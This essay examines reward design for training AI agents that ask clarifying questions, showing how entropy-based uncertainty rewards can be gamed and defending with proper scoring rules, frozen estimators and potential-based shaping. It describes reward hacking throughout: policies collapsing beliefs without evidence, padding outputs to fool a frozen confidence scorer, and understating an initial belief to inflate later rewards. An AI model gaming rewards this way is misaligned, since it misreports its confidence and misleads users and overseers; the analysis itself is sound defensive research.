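# Proper scoring rules and frozen belief estimators as defenses against gaming of uncertainty rewards

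## How an agent can earn a reward for certainty without learning anything

An uncertainty reward is a training signal for AI agents that ask their users questions. The agent is rewarded when its measured uncertainty about what the user wants falls, on the reasoning that the answer to a good question narrows down the possibilities. But an agent that grows more confident without any new evidence gets the same reward. Designers have two main defenses. One is to score the agent's belief against what the user really wanted, using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which honest probabilities get the best expected score. The other is to take the belief from a separate model that isn't updated during training.

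### The training set-up

Many requests to an assistant are underspecified, meaning that several wishes fit the same words. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "book me a flight next week", which leaves open the date, the departure airport and the budget. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a question about a company's operating loss carryforward, asked of a table that lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The agent has no access to the intent, which is what the user actually wants, and works only from the conversation so far.

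The model under training, called the policy, decides at each turn whether to ask something, what to ask, or how to act. Training takes thousands of conversations, too many for human volunteers, so a second language model plays the user. This user simulator is given the user's true intent and answers accordingly; Li and colleagues used a fixed copy of GPT-4o. A designer can therefore use the true intent to compute rewards, even though the policy is never given it.

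Prompting does not reliably make a model good at asking questions. Li and colleagues prompted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to choose at each turn between asking and answering, and it asked on 41% of the clear queries but only 33% of the ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning on example conversations produced a model that never asked. A reward for the finished task helps, but it arrives late and gives little information about any single question. As Kong and colleagues point out, an agent that draws out the right details but then gets the booking wrong earns zero, the same as one that asked nothing. These problems make it appealing to reward each fall in uncertainty as it happens.

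The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For one request it samples a group of conversations from the current policy and gives each a reward r. It then computes an advantage for each conversation:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes the tokens (word fragments) that the policy wrote in above-average conversations more probable, and those in below-average conversations less probable. Suppose four conversations earn 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50. The mean is 0.20 and the advantages are about −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and +1.70, so the update makes the policy more likely to repeat what it did in the fourth. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a variant that uses groups of 32 conversations and subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In every version, the update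 depends only on how much reward each conversation earned, not on why it earned it.

### Belief, entropy and information gain

A belief is a probability distribution over the possible intents. Take a request that could mean three things, A, B or C (say the cheapest flight, the fastest, or a refundable one), and suppose the evidence in the conversation supports them with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Entropy measures how spread out such a belief is:

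H(b) = −Σ b(i) ln b(i)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.03 nats, compared with 1.10 for an even split over three intents and 0 for complete certainty.

Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from hearing the answer to a question. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, used it to choose questions for a language model in medical diagnosis and games of Twenty Questions. They show that for a yes-or-no question whose answer depends only on the intent, the gain equals the entropy of the answer. "Is it A?" has even odds of a yes, so its gain is 0.69 nats, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. The gain for "Is it C?" is 0.50 nats. The gain is zero for a question that the user would answer the same way whatever they wanted.

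To reward certainty, a designer has to measure the model's beliefs. One way is to have the model write them down. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), the agent writes a belief line just before each action, while *Agent-BRACE* (2026) describes beliefs stated as claims with uncertainty labels. The other way is to use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each next token. When a written-out intent is appended to the conversation, the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens measures how likely the intent is under the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the true goal before and after each exchange, averaging over tokens so that long goals do not count for more. Scoring every candidate intent this way and converting the scores to probabilities that sum to one gives a full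 distribution.

Being a number between 0 and 1 does not make either reading trustworthy. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that token-level measures of a model's certainty are not probabilities of being correct without further calibration, which checks that stated probabilities match how often the statements are true.

### Payment for an empty exchange

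Suppose the policy in the three-intent example asks "Is there anything else?" and the user replies "No, that's all." The exchange carries no information about A, B or C, so the belief should stay at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If it moves to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) instead, its entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.11 nats, and a reward equal to the fall in entropy is 0.92 nats.

That is more than the 0.69 nats an honest policy can expect from its best yes-or-no question. The formula does not include the true intent, so the reward is the same whether the user wanted A, B or C. If the policy then acts on A, it will be wrong half the time, although it estimates only a 2% chance of error. This is belief collapse, in which a belief concentrates on one intent without supporting evidence.

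Rewards of this form are already in use, though not always in systems that interact with users. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) adds a bonus when a game-playing agent reduces the entropy of its beliefs about hidden parameters and relic locations.

### Why training leads there

The policy can learn to game the reward without intending to deceive. Sampled conversations differ by chance in how sharply peaked the final belief is. Those with a sharper peak earn more, and GRPO makes everything the policy wrote in them more probable. If the policy writes its belief as a line of text, the update directly reinforces the confident line, along with whatever question came before it. Even slight differences between conversations have this effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales small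 gaps in reward up to full-sized advantages.

The route is less direct when the reward is based on token likelihoods. The same weights determine both the questions and the belief, so every update to the questioning also shifts the belief. Deng and colleagues block the most obvious path by treating the likelihood score as a fixed number during each update, so that training does not adjust the weights simply to raise it. They deliberately keep the policy's own model as the scorer so that the reward reflects the policy's own change of belief. Li and colleagues instead use a frozen model, on the grounds that a score computed under the policy can drift as the policy changes.

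Earning the reward by collapse is also easier than earning it honestly, because the policy only has to report a broad belief before the exchange and a narrow one after. Earning it honestly requires finding a question that separates the intents, phrasing it so that the user gives a usable answer, and revising the belief correctly.

### What happens when confidence is the reward

The best evidence on this pressure comes from mathematics, where several groups have trained models by rewarding their confidence in their own answers, without an answer key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested such rewards systematically in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer). They conclude that all these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, amplifying preferences it already has.

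Their derivation starts with a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own sampled answers. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Full optimization in one round would raise p to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which multiplies the odds of the favorite by e^(1/β). Put the three-intent example into this formula with β = 1, and A goes from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98 in four rounds, with no evidence entering at any point. Actual training covers only part of that distance in each round, but the direction is the same. If the initial favorite is right, the sharpening helps. If it is wrong, the model becomes surer of its mistake.

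In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority reward. At first, its accuracy on three competition tests matched or beat that of a model trained with the correct answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned four training settings across five confidence rewards and found that nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. When the reward was for low entropy per token, the model repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

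Results on single problems support the sharpening account. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low entropy. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident without changing whether its top answer was right.

Small datasets are an exception. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more consistently did. He et al. suggest that a model can overfit a few problems without changing its general behavior. I would not rely on this exception when training a questioner, because the datasets Li et al. use contain about 7,000 to 19,000 queries.

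Confidence rewards can also improve accuracy. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, rewarding it only for how far its next-token probabilities departed from uniform. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 54% to 61%, against 64% for a model trained with correct answers, and it did better than that model on code. When they optimized the confidence measure directly as a loss, performance collapsed. When they had a fixed copy of the original model compute the confidence score, the policy learned, near step 100, to append an already solved problem to its answers, which raised the score but ruined accuracy. The policy did not learn this trick when the evolving policy itself computed the score, so freezing the scorer does not by itself prevent gaming if the score still rewards confidence.

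None of these experiments involved a user, and certainty about tokens is a different quantity from certainty about intents. But this difference probably makes the problem worse when the question is about intent. A model that reasons longer about a mathematics problem can have good grounds for becoming more confident, because the problem determines its answer. When a request is underspecified, the missing fact is in the user's head, so only the user's reply, and no amount of reasoning, can justify raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.98.

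### Two choices for the designer

The three-intent failure combines two independent design choices. The first is whether to score the belief by its own entropy or against the true intent, which is already available in the training set-up. The second is whether the belief comes from the policy or from a frozen estimator, a separate model that reads the conversation and does not change during training. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines both kinds of score for a frozen model that guesses what type of user is speaking. Li and colleagues also use a frozen model, with the correct answer to the query in place of the intent.

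| | The policy holds the belief | A frozen estimator holds the belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Scored by its own entropy** | Pays when the policy's belief becomes more concentrated (the three-intent example) | Pays when the separate model's belief becomes more concentrated (Wan and colleagues, entropy version) |
| **Scored against the true intent** | Pays when the policy gives the true intent more probability (Deng and colleagues) | Pays when the separate model gives the true intent more probability (Wan and colleagues, accuracy versions; Li and colleagues, through the correct answer) |

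## Scoring the agent's belief against the user's true intent

An agent can earn an entropy reward by collapsing its belief, because entropy measures only how concentrated the belief is. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) separates sharpness, the concentration of a forecast, from calibration, the agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Judging calibration requires outcomes, which are available in training because the simulated user's true intent is known. A scoring rule uses that intent to assign a number to the agent's belief, and the designer needs a rule under which an honest belief earns the most.

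### Proper scoring rules

Let p be the belief that the conversation supports and q the belief that the agent states. If the true intent is i, the agent receives the score S(q, i). Averaged over what the user might want, the expected score is

Σ p(i) S(q, i)

The rule is proper if no statement q has a better expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. Some papers define scores so that higher is better, and others so that lower is better (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Here a higher log score is better and a lower Brier score is better.

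In training, p for each intent is the share of all simulated conversations that read like this one in which the user had that intent. Training favors whatever scores best on average, so the policy doesn't need to want to be honest. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) likewise prefers strictly proper rules even for choosing a statistical model's parameters, where no human forecaster is involved.

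The log score is S(q, i) = ln q(i), the logarithm of the probability given to the true intent. The expected loss from stating q instead of p is

Σ p(i) ln p(i) − Σ p(i) ln q(i) = Σ p(i) ln [p(i) / q(i)]

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two beliefs. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that ln x is at most x − 1:

Σ p(i) ln [q(i) / p(i)] ≤ Σ p(i) [q(i) / p(i) − 1] = Σ q(i) − Σ p(i) = 0

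Equality requires q(i) = p(i) for every intent, so the log score is strictly proper and a misreport costs exactly the KL divergence.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated belief and the outcome. Write y(j) = 1 for the true intent and 0 for the others. Then

B(q, i) = Σ (q(j) − y(j))² = 1 − 2q(i) + Σ q(j)²

Averaging over p and completing the square gives

expected Brier score = [1 − Σ p(j)²] + Σ (q(j) − p(j))²

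The agent's report does not affect the bracketed expression. The last term is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is also strictly proper, and a misreport worsens the expected score by the squared distance between q and p.

In the three-intent example, the conversation supports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the collapsed agent states (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Collapse lowers the expected log score from −1.03 to −2.31 and raises the expected Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.62 to 0.97. Half the time the user wants A, and the collapsed belief's log score is then 0.67 nats better than the honest one's. Otherwise it is 3.40 nats worse if the user wants B, or 3.00 nats worse if the user wants C.

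### Why asking still pays

A reward that removed the incentive to collapse would be useless if it also removed the incentive to ask. Under the log score, the incentive to ask keeps exactly the size that information theory gives it. Suppose the agent is honest and calibrated, meaning that its stated belief always equals p. Before a question, its expected log score is Σ p(i) ln p(i), which is minus the entropy of its belief. After an answer a, the belief becomes p(· | a) and the expected log score is minus the entropy of that new belief. The expected rise is therefore

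H(p) − Σ P(a) H(p(· | a))

where P(a) is the probability of each answer. This is the information gain of the question.

The question "Is it A?" separates A from B and C. A yes leaves no uncertainty, while a no leaves probabilities of (0, 0.6, 0.4), with an entropy of 0.67 nats. Each answer has probability 0.5, so the expected entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.34 nats and the expected log score rises by 0.69 nats. The expected Brier score improves by 0.38, falling from 0.62 to 0.24, because it is 0 after a yes and 0.48 after a no.

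The rise in log score from any single exchange also has a simple form. Deng and colleagues derive it for their likelihood reward:

ln [P(answer | true intent) / P(answer)]

The reward is large when the user's answer was much more likely given the true intent than it was overall. For "Is it A?" the ratio of these two probabilities is 1/0.5 whichever intent is true, so the agent always earns the log of that ratio, 0.69 nats. For "Is it C?" it earns 1.61 nats if the user wants C and 0.22 if not, for an average of 0.50. Every user in the example answers no to "Is there anything else?", so the ratio is 1 and an agent that updates honestly earns nothing. An agent that collapses its belief after that answer loses 1.28 nats on average, whereas the entropy reward would have given it 0.92.

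A theorem in Gneiting and Raftery extends the result beyond the log score. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest agent with belief p, where higher is better. A rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex (bowl-shaped) and the payoffs for each stated belief q form the plane that touches the bowl at q. If the agent misreports, its payoffs form a plane that lies below the bowl at its true belief, so its expected score is lower. Convexity also means that G is on average at least as high after an answer as before it. An honest, calibrated agent therefore never expects asking to lower its score under any proper rule, although only the log score measures the improvement as information gain.

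The equality depends on calibration as well as honesty. An agent's score can fall if it asks a good question but misreads the reply. The lower score is the right signal for learning to read replies, but it adds noise to the signal about which questions are worth asking. The equality also holds for the final score minus the initial score, but a policy can inflate that difference if it can deliberately state a poor belief at the start. The next section discusses this problem.

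### Rules that look similar and reward collapse

Small changes to a proper rule can bring the original problem back. The table gives expected values in the three-intent example under six rules.

| Rule | Honest (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Collapsed (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | Everything on A | Best statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.03 | −2.31 | −∞ | Honest |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.00 | Honest |
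| Probability given to the truth (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.495 | 0.50 | Everything on A |
| Sum of absolute errors (lower is better) | 1.24 | 1.01 | 1.00 | Everything on A |
| Whether the top intent is right (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No difference |
| Fall in entropy from the honest belief (higher is better) | 0 | 0.92 | 1.03 | Everything on A |

The most tempting mistake is to reward the agent with the probability it gave to the true intent. This reward depends on the truth, but its expected value, Σ p(i) q(i), is an average of the true probabilities weighted by the agent's reported ones, so the agent maximizes it by putting all the weight on the most likely intent. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and warn that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

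Absolute error fails in the same way. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, proposes adding a penalty to the training reward equal to the absolute difference between the model's probability for its chosen option and 1 or 0, depending on whether the option was right. The aim is to discourage inflated confidence. If the option is right with probability p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

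p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

The expected penalty is linear in q, so the model minimizes it by stating 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5. For an option that is right 60% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.48 if the model honestly states 0.6, but 0.40 if it states 1. Scoring a full list of intents this way has the same flaw, because the absolute errors sum to 2(1 − q(i)), which is equivalent to the linear score. Squaring the difference makes the honest statement optimal. Sahoo sketches the absolute-error penalty as future work and does not train with it.

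A reward for assigning the highest probability to the user's true intent is proper but not strictly proper. It neither encourages nor discourages collapsing the belief onto the most likely intent, so whether collapse occurs depends on other training pressures.

Weighting the score by a factor w(i) that varies with the true intent can also make a proper rule improper. Under the log score, the best statement is then proportional to p(i)w(i) instead of p(i). Deng and colleagues apply such a weight when they average a log-likelihood over the tokens of the written-out intent. They keep the likelihood out of the gradient, so the weight affects which questions get the highest reward but does not train the belief directly. If a designer trained a stated belief on the same average, and B's description were twice as long as the others, the best statement would be about (0.59, 0.18, 0.24).

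GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect, because all conversations in a group share one true intent. Suppose half of the conversations in each group end in the honest belief and half in the collapsed one. The collapsed half scores 0.67 nats higher than the honest half when A is true and at least 3 nats lower when it is not. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1. Since A is true in half of the groups, the average advantage of collapsing is zero. If A had a probability of 0.6, the average would be positive. Subtracting the group mean without dividing avoids this. Gneiting and Raftery note a related problem in weather forecasting, where "skill scores" divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the best possible improvement. These scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

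### Log or Brier

Both rules make honesty optimal, so the choice between them turns on how they treat large errors, rare intents and long lists.

The Brier score lies between 0 and 2. The log score has no lower limit. An agent that gives the true intent a probability of 0.001 scores −6.9, and one that gives it zero scores minus infinity. A single conversation with the wrong intent label can therefore outweigh dozens of correctly labeled ones under the log score, whereas its effect on the Brier score is bounded. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that combining an unbounded score with a task reward is also risky, because the agent can get a higher total reward by deliberately answering wrongly.

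The usual fix is to clip the log score, for instance by treating any probability below 0.01 as 0.01. This breaks propriety for rare intents. Once an intent's stated probability is below the clip, lowering it further carries no further penalty, and the agent can raise its expected score by moving that probability to other intents. For a single intent, stating zero gives a higher expected score than stating the true probability if the true probability is below about 2.7 times the clip. With a clip of 0.01, the agent therefore does best to state zero for an intent that 2% of users have.

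Setting a minimum for each stated probability works better than setting a minimum for the score. If the format requires the agent to give every listed intent at least 1%, the worst log score is −4.61, and reporting its true belief still maximizes the agent's expected score as long as that belief gives every intent at least 1%. If the agent believes an intent is less likely than that, its best allowed report is 1%, a slight overestimate, whereas clipping the score would have led it to report zero.

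The log and Brier scores also differ most in their sensitivity to errors about rare intents. If there are two intents and the agent states a probability of 0.1% for one whose true probability is 1%, the error raises the expected penalty by 0.014 nats under the log score and by 0.00016 under the Brier score. If the true probability is instead 50% and the agent states 49.1%, also an error of 0.9 percentage points, the increase is 0.00016 under both scores. The log score therefore penalizes nearly ruling out a rare intent almost ninety times as heavily as an equal error in the middle of the range. This is an argument for the log score when the agent must not overlook a rare intent, such as a traveler's need for a refundable ticket.

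With many possible intents, the Brier score barely rewards early questions. If 100 intents are equally likely, a question that halves the list improves the expected Brier score only from 0.99 to 0.98, while halving a list of two improves it by 0.5. Under the log score, every such halving improves the expected score by 0.69 nats.

The log score depends only on the probability given to the true intent. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 theorem by José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, the log score is the only proper rule with this property, apart from rescaling and terms that do not depend on the stated belief. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, the beliefs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) both give B 30%, but if the user wants B, the first has a Brier score of 0.78 and the second has a score of 0.74.

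A sum of proper scoring rules is also proper, so designers can combine the log and Brier scores. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier for routing legal documents on the log score plus a quadratic score. The log score is meant to give strong gradients on confident mistakes, and the bounded quadratic score is meant to keep a few mislabeled examples from dominating. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trains a multiple-choice model on the same kind of sum for similar reasons. Adding the Brier score does not cap the log term, so the sum still needs the floor on stated probabilities. For beliefs about intent, the log score with that floor is the better default when the list of intents is long or rare intents matter. The Brier score suits a short list with unreliable labels.

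Some intents are quantities, such as a budget or a delivery date, for which a close guess is better than a distant one. Neither rule gives credit for putting probability near the true value. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to the question "is it below x?" at every threshold x and adds up the results.

### Listing the intents and eliciting the probabilities

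The agent needs a list of possible intents before it can assign probabilities to them. Damani and colleagues call it generally impractical to enumerate and score every answer when the number of possible answers is very large, and a free-form request can have countless interpretations. But the true intent is already available during training, so the list needs only a handful of plausible alternatives to it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows one way to use such a list. A model receives the original question, one hypothesis about its meaning, the clarifying question and the user's answer, and rates how well the hypothesis fits the dialogue.

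The list must not reveal which intent is the true one. If a dataset supplied the true intent and a language model wrote the alternatives, the policy may learn to recognize the difference in style, and its beliefs will then be accurate in training but useless afterwards. Antunes and colleagues guard against such shortcuts in their synthetic data by training a simple classifier on surface features such as length and checking that it cannot predict the label. The same test works for a list of intents. Shuffling the list for each conversation removes order as a clue and averages out language models' tendency to favor options by their position.

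No list of possible intents covers everything, so the list should include "none of these". Without that option, an agent can't state its belief honestly when the user wants something unlisted. The option has to be the right answer in some conversations, which the designer can arrange by leaving the true intent off the list. If it is never right, the agent correctly learns to assign it zero probability.

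How often the designer does this also affects the agent's beliefs after training. Antunes and colleagues correct for it by shifting the log-odds of "none of these" to account for the difference between the rate in their calibration data and the rate in use. If the option is right in 10% of training conversations but only 2% of real ones, a stated probability of 30% should become about 7%. When two entries both describe what the user wants, Antunes and colleagues add their probabilities before taking the logarithm, so the agent doesn't have to guess which wording the designer preferred.

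The simplest way to elicit the agent's belief is to have it write a percentage beside each intent. The set-up must check that the percentages sum to 100, or rescale them so that they do. Otherwise the agent can write 100% beside every intent and get a perfect log score in every conversation.

Rounding a model's stated confidence to a whole percentage does little harm. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) have a model state its confidence in an answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Their loss averages the squared error over the model's probabilities for each of these numbers, and they prove that the model minimizes it by putting all its probability on the number nearest the true probability that the answer is correct. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this loss reduced the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, a set of questions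 that require combining several documents.

The alternative is to label the intents with letters and read the probability that the model gives each letter as its next token, as Gan and colleagues do for multiple-choice questions. This avoids written numbers and allows training directly on the score. However, Damani and colleagues measured confidence by the token probabilities of a model's final answer and found them badly inflated, because the model had usually settled on the answer while reasoning. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.36, compared with 0.03 for a model trained to write down its confidence. A designer who uses letter probabilities should therefore read them before the policy's reasoning settles on one interpretation.

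A shorter format asks only for the most likely intent and its probability q. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) adapts the Brier score to this case. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)², a wrong one scores −q², and a stated probability of zero scores zero either way. This format leaves out part of the belief. If A is the most likely intent, a question that moves probability between B and C but leaves A at 0.5 earns no reward, even though it may be half the work of finding out what the user wants. There is some evidence that training on the top answer also improves the rest of the distribution. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), the reward covered only the final answer, but reinforcement learning also improved the Brier score of the full stated distribution on three sets of exam questions.

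### Training a belief through guesses

A policy can also learn an honest belief without ever receiving a score for the whole distribution. It draws a guess a from its own belief q and receives a reward of correctness minus stated probability:

r = c(a) − q(a)

where c(a) is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. Antunes and colleagues give a short proof that this follows the Brier score. Policy-gradient training multiplies the reward by the gradient of ln q(a). Averaged over guesses, the update is

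Σ q(a) [c(a) − q(a)] ∇ ln q(a) = Σ [c(a) − q(a)] ∇q(a) = −½ ∇ Σ (q(a) − c(a))²

The first step uses the identity q(a) ∇ln q(a) = ∇q(a). The last expression is −1/2 times the gradient of the Brier score, so a small step along it lowers the score.

With an honest belief of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a guess of A scores +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. A guess of B scores +0.7 30% of the time and −0.3 the other 70%. Every guess averages zero, so training leaves the belief unchanged. For the collapsed agent, a guess of A averages −0.48 and a guess of B averages +0.29, so training moves the belief back toward the honest one.

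Without the subtraction, the average update is the gradient of the linear score, which is the probability given to the truth. An ordinary reward for correct guesses therefore pushes the belief toward collapse, even though every reward depends on the true intent. The subtracted probability must also stay fixed during the update. If the gradient passes through it, the policy maximizes a different quantity, and its best belief in the example is about (0.42, 0.32, 0.27), which is too flat.

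Antunes and colleagues consider this reward useful when only the result of the chosen action is visible. If a document is sent to the wrong office, for example, the result shows that the office was wrong but not which one was right. When a user simulator provides the true intent, a designer can instead compute the Brier score directly and avoid the noise from sampling guesses.

### From weather forecasts to trained agents

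The theory behind these rewards is older than machine learning. Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic score in 1950, in a weather journal, to verify forecasts stated as probabilities. I. J. Good introduced the log score in 1952. John McCarthy characterized all proper scoring rules for a finite set of outcomes in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed their representation by convex functions in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made that representation rigorous and extended it to general outcomes. For much of this history, the rules served to elicit a person's honest opinion. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a more recent use, fitting probability distributions to data.

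Research on planning under partial observation, where an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world, reached the same idea from the other direction. Researchers there already wanted to reward agents for reducing entropy, but calculating the exact belief requires a model of the world that they often lack. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, replace the entropy with a reward for correct predictions. An agent that earns 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one expects the largest probability in its belief, max p. They show that, after a constant shift, this reward traces planes that touch the curve of negative entropy from below. With n possibilities, the gap is

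−H(p) − max p + ln(e + n − 1)

The gap is 0.02 nats for the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and is largest at complete certainty, where it reaches 0.55 nats. Offering the agent more bets with different stakes adds planes and narrows the gap. The log score is the limit of this process, because stating a belief amounts to choosing the plane that touches the curve at that belief.

Satsangi and colleagues tested the approach on video from a shopping mall. At each step, one network chose one of ten cameras, and a second network predicted which of 2,500 floor cells a shopper occupied. The camera network received a reward when the prediction was right. It tracked people better than random choice or a network rewarded for having the shopper in view. The predictor learned from the shoppers' true positions and not from the reward, so making it overconfident would not have increased the camera network's reward.

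No published run appears to train an agent on the probabilities it states over a user's possible intents. The closest work involving users bases rewards on likelihoods instead. Deng and colleagues report a 3.7% improvement in task success with such a reward, compared with agents that could not ask for clarification. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) builds on the same reward to train a single model that writes questions for both the user and a verifier. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer. These rewards depend on the truth, but none requires the agent to state a distribution over alternatives.

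The closest work on stated distributions involves no user. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25,000 medical cases to list three diagnoses with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct diagnoses minus the average squared error of the confidences. The model's coverage of the correct diagnoses was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for a model trained to give one diagnosis and sampled three times. Its confidences were also better calibrated for the set as a whole, but the accuracy of its first-listed diagnosis was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.55. The experiment supports training a stated distribution with a proper score, but it does not test whether that score also teaches a model what to ask, because the model was given a fixed description of each patient and could not ask for more.

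## Turning the score into a reward for each question

The simplest way to use a proper score is to apply it once, to the agent's belief at the end of the conversation. This keeps honesty optimal but, like a reward for completing the task, gives little guidance about any single question. Under GRPO, a pointless question in a good conversation gets as much credit as the question that resolved the uncertainty. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to draw out what users want, criticizes end-of-conversation rewards for the same reason.

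Another weakness of pass-or-fail rewards is that if every conversation in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, call this advantage collapse and find that it affects a substantial share of training groups, especially for smaller models. Conversations rarely get equal log scores, but a log score still doesn't show which question raised it.

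The remedy is to score the belief after every answer and reward each turn with the change:

r(t) = S(b(t), i) − S(b(t−1), i)

Here b(t) is the belief after turn t and i is the true intent. Suppose the user in the three-intent example wants B, and the agent asks "Is it A?", then "Is there anything else?", then "Is it B?". An honest belief in B rises from 0.3 to 0.6, stays there, and reaches 1. Under the log score, the three questions earn 0.69, 0 and 0.51 nats.

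### Why the changes add up safely

Added over a whole conversation of T turns, the rewards come to

Σ [S(b(t), i) − S(b(t−1), i)] = S(b(T), i) − S(b(0), i)

Every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so these scores cancel and the sum telescopes. In the example, the total is ln 1 − ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats, and any other sequence of beliefs with the same start and end would have earned the same total. A bonus at every turn for the level of the belief would instead reward extra turns.

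Telescoping is the basis of potential-based reward shaping, introduced by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A potential Φ(s) is a number attached to each state s of a task, for instance its closeness to the goal. The designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The additions sum to

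γ^T Φ(s(T)) − Φ(s(0))

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem that shaping of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Apart from rescaling the original reward, no other form of added reward for transitions does this in every task. A policy may still receive added reward for single steps around a loop, but it cannot raise its total by looping.

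With the log score of the belief as the potential, several conditions matter:

- **The end of the conversation.** In episodes of finite length, the potential of every terminal state must be zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ (2017). A final log score is zero only if the agent is certain and right. Rewarding the changes therefore does alter the objective, by adding the final score to it. The theorem still guarantees that the turn-by-turn rewards don't distort this combined objective of task reward plus final score.
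- **Dependence on the whole conversation.** A belief depends on everything said so far, not only on the latest reply. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that take the full history as input.
- **Change during training.** If the policy's own weights supply the belief, the potential shifts with each update. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives potentials that vary over time.
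- **Matching discounts.** If the designer discounts later rewards but pays plain differences, an early rise followed by an equal fall leaves a small profit. Setting γ to 1 avoids this.
- **Independence from the agent's choices at the start.** The term Φ(s(0)) is harmless only because it is the same for every policy. If the agent writes the initial belief itself, it isn't.

### When the agent states its own starting point

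Suppose the policy writes a belief before its first question and another after each answer. The total reward subtracts the initial score, so the policy gains by making that score worse. In the example, the honest initial belief is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with an expected log score of −1.03. If the policy writes (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) instead, the expected score is −3.69. It can then ask an uninformative question, write the honest belief, and receive an average reward of 2.66 nats, compared with 0.69 for the best yes-or-no question under honest reporting.

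The 1% floor on stated probabilities limits the gain to that amount, and without a floor the gain is unlimited. Under the Brier score, the same trick gains 0.93, more than the 0.62 an honest agent could gain by learning the intent for certain. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it makes the honest report the best one only when the score counts in the agent's favor.

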